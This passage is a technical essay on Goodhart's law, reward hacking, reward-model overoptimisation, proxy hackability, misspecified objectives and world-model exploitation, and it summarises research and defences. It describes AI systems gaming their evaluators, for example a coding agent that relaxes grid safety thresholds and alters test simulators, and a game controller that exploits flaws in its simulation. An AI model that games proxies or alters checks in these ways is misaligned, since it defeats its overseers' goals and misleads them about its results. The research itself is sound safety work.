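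*n*\* = exp( (*μ*<sub>c</sub> − *μ*<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(*σ*<sub>w</sub> − *σ*<sub>c</sub>)²) ).

If right answers average one point higher, the turning point comes at about 23 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.4, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. So a modest change in the evaluator can move the turning point from a number of candidates that engineers use every day to one they may never reach.

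### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which choosing by a proxy can go wrong.

*Regressional* failure is the optimiser's curse. A basketball coach who recruits by height gets good players, but not as good as you would expect from their height, because ability depends only partly on height.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, height usually helps a basketball player, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and would not have made a good centre.

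*Causal* failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

*Adversarial* failure requires someone with a different aim who knows about the proxy. For example, a player who hears that the coach recruits by height can put lifts in his shoes.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is not really Goodhart's law. That seems fair as a point about the slogan, since the score always remains worth using in the example with normal errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign". The correlation between score and value weakens among the top candidates, but their value keeps rising. The extremal kind is closer to what people usually fear, and harder to anticipate because the measure works well on every ordinary case.

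### What happened to real reward models

Most of the evidence comes from reward models, networks that learn to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The standard starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose, then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified objective in a way that fails the intended goal. They warned against extrapolating their curves, because their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

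Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails, an obvious possible cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, but found little sign of them. The scores that two open reward models gave to random and to ordinary text mostly looked light-tailed. Errors that were light-tailed and independent of value should not have produced the decline. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on value, though they allow that stronger searches might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

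Yano and colleagues found evidence for dependence. They used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In such cases, a large enough search will tend to select a wrong answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical size, and show the decline on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the size of the decline using a small, three-billion-parameter Llama model to generate answers and an open reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning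 tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Other tests suggest that such declines are uncommon with the number of candidates people normally use. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the answers as a whole. All six involved writing Python programs. One of these reward models did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy with only two candidates, and two of those lost about 17 points.

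Yano and colleagues conclude from their results that reward hacking is frequent, while Gui and colleagues find it rare. The difference is partly due to the number of answers sampled, since a problem that appears at 1,000 answers can't be seen in a pool of 32. The choice of reward model also matters. Neither result gives a general rate for AI systems, and none of these experiments used language models close to the best of 2026.

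Averages over all answers can easily miss the problem. Gui and colleagues show that if *Q*(*u*) is the average true value of answers at position *u* in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then the winner's expected value is

∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) · *N* *u*<sup>*N*−1</sup> d*u*.

The second factor concentrates near the top of the ranking as N grows. With 64 candidates, about half of the weight falls on the top one per cent. A fault confined to that one per cent barely affects overall accuracy, yet it can determine much of what the system produces. In practice, though, the overall ability to rank right answers above wrong ones predicted trouble about as well as a measure taken only from the top.

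### Limiting the search

The simplest precaution is to reduce N, the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to choose a cap on N for each affected combination and the other half to test it. In the six bad programming cases, the caps raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Choosing a cap this way requires known correct answers, which designers often lack. Yano and colleagues avoid this requirement by fitting two bell curves to the scores alone and treating the lower curve as the wrong answers. Their rule helped where reward hacking occurred but did not improve accuracy elsewhere.

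Quantilisation limits the search in a different way. The system picks a candidate at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of what some trusted base process would produce, instead of taking the best one. This makes any particular outcome at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base process. In the earlier example, where one plan in 10,000 covers the robot's lens, a robot that picks at random from the top one per cent of plans will cover it at most one per cent of the time, whereas a robot that takes the best of 100,000 plans almost certainly will.

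The drawback is that the system gives up what a longer search could find. In the example with normal errors, a random choice from the top one per cent is worth about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base process. If one plan in 50 covers the lens, every plan in the top one per cent may do so. Best-of-N with a small N offers much the same protection, since it can make an outcome at most N times as likely.

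When errors are small but heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no less than a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the candidates, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and value. A correlation of 0.9 would allow designers to discard only about half the candidates. A correlation of 0.99 would allow them to keep only the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top one per cent would require 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stronger selection. With a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the score remains informative down to about one candidate in 50 billion.

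Engineers who train a language model against a reward model usually limit the search with a penalty. Training maximises the model's average score minus *β* times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for each answer divided by the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

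Suppose the old model's scores follow the Student's *t* distribution used in the table. A new model that produces answers scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 raises its average score by about 15, and its divergence is about 0.15. If it instead produces answers scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003. Because divergence depends on the logarithm of an answer's improbability, it penalises extremely improbable answers too little. Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find such a policy, and the two reward models they tested did not reward one. When they searched for high-scoring nonsense, using it one per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.

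Huang and colleagues use a penalty known as the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the ratio of the probabilities rather than its logarithm. The two policies in the example would have divergences of about 90,000 and 90 million. Huang and colleagues prove that their method, unlike best-of-N, does not deteriorate as the number of candidates grows, but it cannot make up for a bad reward model. If *ε* is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers, and *C* is the average ratio of an ideal policy's probabilities to the base model's, then in some cases every method falls short of the ideal policy by at least ¼√(*C*ε²). If the ideal answer has a one per cent chance under the base model, *C* is 100. With a typical error of 0.05, the loss in those cases is at least 0.125, however much computing power the designers use.

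Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, which is known as pessimism. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can score reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. On BigBench-Hard it raised accuracy from 1.7 to 11 per cent, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1 per cent. The reward model was so misleading there that giving its scores any weight lowered accuracy. Favouring familiar answers is a reasonable defence in such cases, although it also penalises unusual correct answers.

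Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation will begin to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on it. The mathematics supports part of this, since no test with N candidates can rule out a decline at a larger N. But Maier and colleagues also treat severe harm as the likely default under strong optimisation, which is harder to accept because the outcome depends so heavily on the type of error and most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested showed no decline.

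### Search during training

Best-of-N compares candidates each time somebody asks a question. Designers can instead compare candidates beforehand and deploy only the winner, as with the reflex robot.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system in which each item is a number. The system shows one item, asks whether the user would prefer a larger or smaller number, and moves by a step that shrinks over time. It follows this formula and never considers alternatives. The designers choose the initial step size by drawing 100,000 values at random and keeping the one that scores best on a simulated user. The designers' simulation underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what users say they want. Across the candidates, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the top-scoring step size gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best available would have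 given 56,539.

Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores. It repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the network itself ever compares options. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this pressure pushes policies towards behaviour whose flaws the evaluator misses, because this is often an easier way to get a high score than doing the task well. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, training can produce a language model that pads everything it writes, even if the language model has no plan to deceive anyone and no representation of the reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses grid worlds and other small artificial environments to measure how far the true reward falls from its peak as training on a proxy becomes more intense.

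A policy like this produces the padded answer on its first attempt, so capping N when the system is in use does not help. The limit has to apply to training.

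## When stronger optimisation turns a small error into a large loss

Limiting a search reduces performance, so designers want to know when they can safely do without a limit. The results on best-of-N selection suggest that this depends on how a measure's errors vary from one candidate to the next, which designers seldom know. Other theorists assume that the objective differs from the intended goal in a specific way and work out what a very strong optimiser would do with it.

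### Proxies that rank two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a policy could improve by the proxy and get worse for the designers. Let *J*<sub>U</sub>(π) be the average total that a policy π earns under the designers' own values *U*, and *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) the average total it earns under the specified reward *R*. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

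*J*<sub>U</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>U</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>R</sub>(π′).

A proxy reward function and the true one are unhackable over a set of policies if the set contains no pair in which the proxy ranks the policy with lower true value higher. A search within such a set can never raise the proxy while lowering the true value.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are worth one point each to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is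 worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If it can also clean a room with some probability, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, six days in ten, earns 0.6 points a day on both the proxy and the true measure. Cleaning the attic five days in ten and the kitchen every day earns less on the proxy (0.5) but more on the true measure (1.5).

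Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are nearly unavoidable when the set of policies contains an *open set*, which means roughly that some policy stays in the set however its action probabilities are slightly changed. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It assumes very little about how the environment responds to the system's actions.

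A policy's average total reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action in that state. Unless two reward functions rank policies the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the argument with gradients, the directions in which each total rises fastest, and extends it to errors in a world model.

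The theorem still applies when designers exclude poor policies by considering only those that score close to the maximum on the proxy. In the household example, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom every day and never the kitchen gets the maximum proxy score of 2, and its work is worth 2 to the owner. A robot that skips the bedroom one day in a hundred but cleans the kitchen daily scores 1.99, and its work is worth 2.99. The theorem also applies when designers consider only nearly deterministic policies.

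With a finite list of policies, however, every true reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that does not copy its ranking. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The proxy is a reward function reached along the way, under which two policies tie but no pair has yet switched places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement left out: the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in the opposite order, or as all equal.

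The set of policies that involve no randomness is finite, so the exception covers a natural case. But it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and designers might not think of that proxy or find it useful. Skalse and his co-authors analyse a world with two states and two actions, which has four such policies. Under the simplified reward functions they found, two of the policies could tie, but three could tie only if all four did.

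Hackability also doesn't measure the size of the loss or the chance that a search will lead to it. A reversal that leaves the owner a millionth of a point worse off counts as much as one in which the house burns down. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for a related reason. It counts complicated behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but would be wonderful for the designers, even when that behaviour is very unlikely to arise, such as a robot solving climate change by accident while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward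 than the reference policy. By this test, the proxy that omits the kitchen would not count as hackable if the reference policy were to clean each room every other day, because that policy is worth 1.5 and any policy that maximises the proxy is worth at least 2.

### Objectives that leave something out

Showing that optimisation *will* do harm requires more assumptions about the world. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider designers who care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources. The designers can include only some of the attributes in a robot's objective, and the robot then improves those as far as the resources allow.

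When attributes compete for resources, the robot can raise its score by using up an omitted attribute as long as any of it remains. If the process settles, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its lowest possible level. This gives a general reason for the argument's second premise, that an objective gives high scores to some of the cases it gets wrong.

For example, suppose an office has £4,000 to divide between cleaning and savings. Let *x* be the spending on cleaning and *y* the balance left in the bank, both in thousands of pounds, so that *x* + *y* can be at most 4. The owner's utility is

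*U* = 2 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup> − 2<sup>−*y*</sup>,

which means that each extra thousand spent or saved is worth half as much as the one before. The cleaning robot can order its own supplies, and its score is simply *x*.

| Spent on cleaning (£000) | Bank balance (£000) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,022 |

The robot's score rises all the way down the table. The owner gains from the first extra thousand spent but loses from further spending, and the size of the loss depends on the overdraft limit. If the account cannot go below zero, the owner's utility stops falling at 0.94. With a £10,000 overdraft, it falls to −1,022.

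The loss can be large even when the owner hardly cares about the omitted attribute. Suppose the bank balance matters only one per cent as much, so that the last term becomes 0.01 × 2<sup>−*y*</sup>. Without an overdraft, spending everything now benefits the owner, raising utility from 1.50 to 1.93. With an overdraft of £10,000, utility falls to −8.2, and with one of £20,000, to about −10,500.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every *u*. The theorem also requires that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the first condition holds, then for any level of utility, however bad, complete optimisation pushes the owner's utility below that level when the attribute's lower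 limit is low enough. The loss is unbounded in this sense, although it may be finite for any particular lower limit, such as a fixed overdraft limit.

Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the first condition. If the owner's utility were simply *x* + *y*, every pound the robot moved from the bank to cleaning would leave utility unchanged, and even a huge overdraft would do no harm. The theorem also requires that the robot keeps going until it cannot raise its score any further, and that its objective stays fixed.

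The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which compete for users' limited attention. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern with every pair of attributes as the objective.

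The first of two remedies they consider is to forbid the robot to change anything that its objective omits. Every gain in the score is then a real gain, but the robot may be unable to achieve much. In the office, if the balance has to stay at £3,000, the robot can do nothing, because the other £1,000 has already been spent on cleaning. It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

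The other remedy is to update the objective as the robot works. This cannot guarantee a benefit if the robot may waste resources, because it might empty the bank account for a trivial improvement in cleaning before the owner can react. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the owner can keep rewarding whichever attributes benefit most from extra resources. At the start, moving £1,000 from the bank to cleaning gains 0.25 and loses 0.125, so the owner should reward cleaning. Once the split is even, the owner should stop the robot. This remedy works only if the robot lets the owner change its objective or switch it off.

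### How much information a safe objective needs

An objective that included more of what the designers care about would do better. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much it would have to include before designers could safely give it to an extremely capable agent. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Designers want such objectives so that they can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

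In one example from Marklund and his co-authors, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors detect a dangerous reading and shut something down. The agent can therefore improve its score by relaxing the safety thresholds and altering the simulator so that the tests still pass. Doing this risks a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch this fault once they had thought of it, but Marklund and his co-authors argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

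One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best average result of any policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. *Primordial value* is the best average result of an agent that knows the environment and perfectly maximises a reward function containing no information about the designers' wishes. If an untrained network supplied the rewards, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

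The last ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let *α* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, *τ* the safety threshold, and *b* the primordial value plus half of its standard deviation. If the average result is to reach the threshold, the specified reward *R* must satisfy

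*I*(*U*; *R*) ≥ (1/*α*) × [ *τ* log₂(*τ*/*b*) + (1 − *τ*) log₂((1 − *τ*)/(1 − *b*)) ].

*I*(*U*; *R*) is the mutual information, in bits, between the true and specified rewards. A fixed-length message describing the designers' wishes must contain at least this many bits. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *τ* and one that lands heads with probability *b*.

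Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *α* is one in a million. The bracket is then 3.98 bits, and dividing by *α* gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If designers conveyed their wishes only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need at least 4 million choices, since each conveys at most one bit. That would be a lot of work, but possible. Written text also carries information about what people want, and developers train language models on terabytes of it.

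A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one in 1,000 outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. Each outcome is also randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and the agent will be able to attain the outcomes in only one group. The designers do not know which group this is when they write the objective, but the agent will find out and then choose the highest-scoring outcome in it.

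The objective therefore has to put a good outcome at the top of every group. For the agent to be safe half the time, the top outcomes must on average have a 50% chance of being safe, compared with one in 1,000 for an outcome picked at random. Raising the chance that much takes at least 3.98 bits of information per group. Knowing about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designers have to supply this much information for each of the million groups.

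The bound becomes prohibitive only when outcomes are much harder to attain or safe ones are much rarer. It rises in inverse proportion to attainability, so the designers need half a gigabyte when attainability is one in a billion and about 500 terabytes when it is one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The rarity of safe outcomes matters less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering *b* from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the bracketed term only from about 4 bits to 9.

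Safe outcomes could be far rarer than that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, considers the building game Minecraft. A world of a billion cells, each filled with one of 440 kinds of block, has 440<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> possible states, and almost none of them contain anything like a city. If a safe world needed a million particular blocks in particular places, the bracket in the simple case would be about 4.4 million bits. With an attainability of one in a million, designers would need about half a terabyte.

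Marklund and colleagues suggest even larger numbers for the coding agent. They write that a full record of one outcome might take up terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket is the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to record one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long each record is. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were so rare that picking one out required about as much information as recording it in full.

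### Testing the bound's assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. If they were, the fact that a spotless office is good would be no evidence that the same office is good with one chair moved an inch. In practice, designers rely on objectives that generalise, and a reward model that did not generalise would be useless.

A second version of the theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but *α* is now the probability of reaching *any* outcome in the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps. If similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together, a cell is no easier to reach than any one of its members, so a factor of a million does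 not shrink.

That argument depends on how strongly similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is about one in 1,000, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. If the cells are broad enough for a capable agent to reach some cell in almost any circumstances, the bound falls to about 4 bits. "The floor is clean and nothing is broken" may be such a cell, since an agent could achieve it in almost any office. Marklund and colleagues describe their partition as an extreme case and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

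The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes an agent could bring about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives reason to doubt this, pointing out that the state of the world already reflects human preferences. People have long arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and evolution has fitted them to the air they breathe. Many outcomes within an agent's reach are close to the present state of the world, so they are more likely to be acceptable than outcomes picked at random. This advantage is smaller for an agent powerful enough to bring about almost any outcome.

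The agent in the theorem knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that present systems differ. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, stop before the score reaches its maximum and then freeze the parameters, so the deployed system may not be maximising any objective. The theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as training a system to imitate what people do. It also gives only the minimum number of bits a safe objective must contain, so an objective that meets this minimum may still be unsafe.

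The researchers have since had second thoughts about their definition of catastrophe. Whether the primordial value is catastrophic depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do, and in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* they call it problematic to build such a disputed question into the definition. They now compare results with two other values. *Baseline value*, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value*, *V*<sub>⊥</sub>, is the average value of a history of the world that has nothing to do with human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, such as a random arrangement of blocks at every step. A result *V* is catastrophic to degree *η*, between 0 and 1, if

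*V* ≤ *η* *V*<sub>⊥</sub> + (1 − *η*) *V*<sub>0</sub>.

In a small example, people have moved a marker on a grid most of the way to where they want it and will keep moving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 undoes half of the benefit and is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Unlike hackability, this scale can distinguish a robot that knocks over a vase from one that wrecks a city. The bound on information still holds for any threshold in the permitted range, but calling a result below the threshold a catastrophe requires a separate argument.

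### Weaker optimisation and updated objectives

Under the theorem's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and competent behaviour is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues therefore ask what a less capable agent can achieve with a poor objective. Their answer, Goldilocks' Law, is that some intermediate amount of optimisation can work better than either extreme.

The agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available without any information. It then shifts towards policies that score well on the proxy, but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point, similar to the one engineers use to train language models. A number *λ*, which multiplies the proxy reward, sets the optimisation pressure. According to the theorem, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy and some positive *λ* give a better average result than no optimisation. The only condition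 is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple *k* of the true reward plus random noise, which means the proxy carries very little information about the true reward. At first, the noise is as likely to push the agent towards a bad policy as a good one, so it cancels out on average and leaves the weak signal from the true reward. The true value initially rises at a rate of *k* times the variance in true value among the starting policies.

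If two starting policies are worth 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01. With *k* at 0.1, the average result at first improves by only 0.001 per unit of *λ*. The law therefore guarantees a gain, but it may be small. A suitable proxy exists under the law, but the one designers have may not be suitable, and they cannot use the law to work out when to stop optimising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with reward models showed a similar rise and fall, but the researchers could locate the peak because they had a "gold" score to compare with.

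Limiting capability also gives up much of what people want from advanced AI. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead that the agent keep learning what its designers want while it works. It could learn from their comments on what they see it do, ask them about outcomes it is unsure of, and gather information about their preferences from its surroundings.

The simple case with a million groups shows how much this might save. Designers need 4 million bits because they have to prepare for every group before knowing which one the agent can attain. If the agent finds this out first and then asks them, they have to prepare for only that group, and the minimum drops to about 4 bits. An agent that could ask only whether a particular outcome was safe, one outcome per question, would still have a 50% chance of finding a safe one after about 700 questions.

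Marklund and colleagues offer no theorem for this arrangement. Its benefit depends on the agent asking before it acts and on the designers being able to recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updates can help in their model, but they assume the designers see the true state of the world each time they choose a new objective.

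## Planning with an inaccurate world model

A planner can pursue the right objective and still do harm if it wrongly predicts the results of its actions. Suppose the cleaning robot scores plans by the share of dirt they will actually remove from the floor, which is what its designers want. It has 1,000 plans, and its world model correctly predicts the results of 999. The best of those removes 80 per cent of the dirt. The model predicts that the remaining plan, the fast pass over a thick carpet, will remove 95 per cent, but it will remove only 5 per cent.

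A planner picks the carpet plan every time, because the model's error puts that plan at the top of the list, while a robot that chose at random would pick it one time in a thousand. The average error over all 1,000 plans is only 0.09 percentage points, so the model would look nearly perfect in a test on random plans.

Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses a plan because its world model predicts a better outcome than the plan would produce. It is a form of the optimiser's curse in which the errors are in the model's predictions.

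### Survival in a simulated game

The term "world model" caught on partly through *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They used a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained networks to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. These networks served as a simulated version of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller entirely inside the simulation, using an evolutionary method that favours the variants that survive longest. They then tested the controller in the real game.

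In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to states unlike the training data, where the predictions are wrong. The controller also received the internal state of the predicting network, which gave it more ways to disrupt the simulation.

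They made the simulation harder to exploit by adding randomness to its predictions, through a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers that had nearly perfect scores in the simulation. The top row is weak evidence of exploitation, however, because the simulated monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the agent does. The controller therefore needed no trick to survive and had no attacks to learn from.

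The controller itself does not compare plans. As with the reflex robot, the search took place during training.

### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*World Models* shows that exploitation can happen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks when it is possible at all. Let *J*<sub>p</sub>(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in the real world and *J*<sub>p̂</sub>(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

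*J*<sub>p</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>p</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>p̂</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>p̂</sub>(π′).

This is the definition of hackability, except that the transitions change and the reward stays fixed. It concerns only how the policies are ranked, so a model that overestimates every policy's value by the same amount is not exploitable, however large the error.

Skalse and colleagues' proof for rewards does not carry over to world models, because it relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward. If the reward for one action doubles, so does that action's contribution to the total. Transition probabilities, however, multiply over time. A robot that has to get through two doors, each of which opens with probability *q*, succeeds with probability *q*², so doubling *q* makes success four times as likely. Probabilities also cannot be negative and must add up to one, whereas rewards can take any value.

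The old argument does work for the set of all non-stationary policies, which may act differently at different times. It relies on mixing two policies, because the mixture's value is a weighted average of theirs, both under the model and in the world. Suppose two policies are equally good in the world but the model ranks the first higher. Mixing a small enough amount of a policy that is better in the world into the second produces a policy that beats the first in the world but that the model still ranks below it.

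For ordinary policies, the paper uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities under any transition model. The values of such a function on a small patch of policies determine its values everywhere, so any set containing an open set of policies contains a reversal, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or one of the two value functions is constant. As with rewards, the result still holds if designers consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

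A finite set of policies nearly always has some proxy reward that ranks them differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair. There is no such general guarantee for world models. The paper shows this with a small task that has three policies. One earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it some of the time. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no model can differ from the true one in its ranking. The example gives little reason for concern, since no model of this task is exploitable. The paper leaves open which finite sets are safe.

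Any case of model exploitation can also be described as reward hacking. When an inaccurate world model ranks a worse policy above a better one, a perfect world model with a different reward can produce the same ranking. For each state and action, this reward equals how often the worse policy visits it in the real world minus how often the better policy does. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be redescribed as model exploitation. If the true reward is for pressing the left button and the proxy rewards pressing the right one, the proxy reverses the ranking, but no error about what the buttons lead to could do so, because the true reward depends only on which button is pressed.

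### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since some reversal is almost unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a model *ε*-exploitable if the world favours one policy by more than *ε* while the model favours the other by more than *ε*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> of its face value. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*), so with *γ* at 0.9 the planner looks about ten steps ahead. Let *δ* be the model's largest error about any transition, measured as the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. Exploitation beyond *ε* is impossible if the effective horizon is no longer than

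*H*(*ε*, *δ*) = ½ [ 1 + *ε* + √( (1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ* ) ].

The proof starts from a known limit on the gap between any policy's predicted and real value. If one policy is better by more than *ε* in the world and another is better by more than *ε* in the model, the two prediction errors add up to more than 2*ε*, so at least one exceeds *ε*. The safe horizon is the point at which an error larger than *ε* first becomes possible.

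With *δ* at 0.01 and *ε* at 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Over that horizon, a planner that follows the model loses at most 2 of a possible 11 points, because each of the two predictions can be off by at most 1. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps, consistent with the paper's rule of thumb that a horizon below √(*ε*/*δ*) is safe. The horizon grows this slowly because *ε* stays at 1 while the total possible reward grows. If designers instead tolerate an error of one eleventh of the total, the same share as in the 11-step case, the more accurate model is safe for 1,001 steps.

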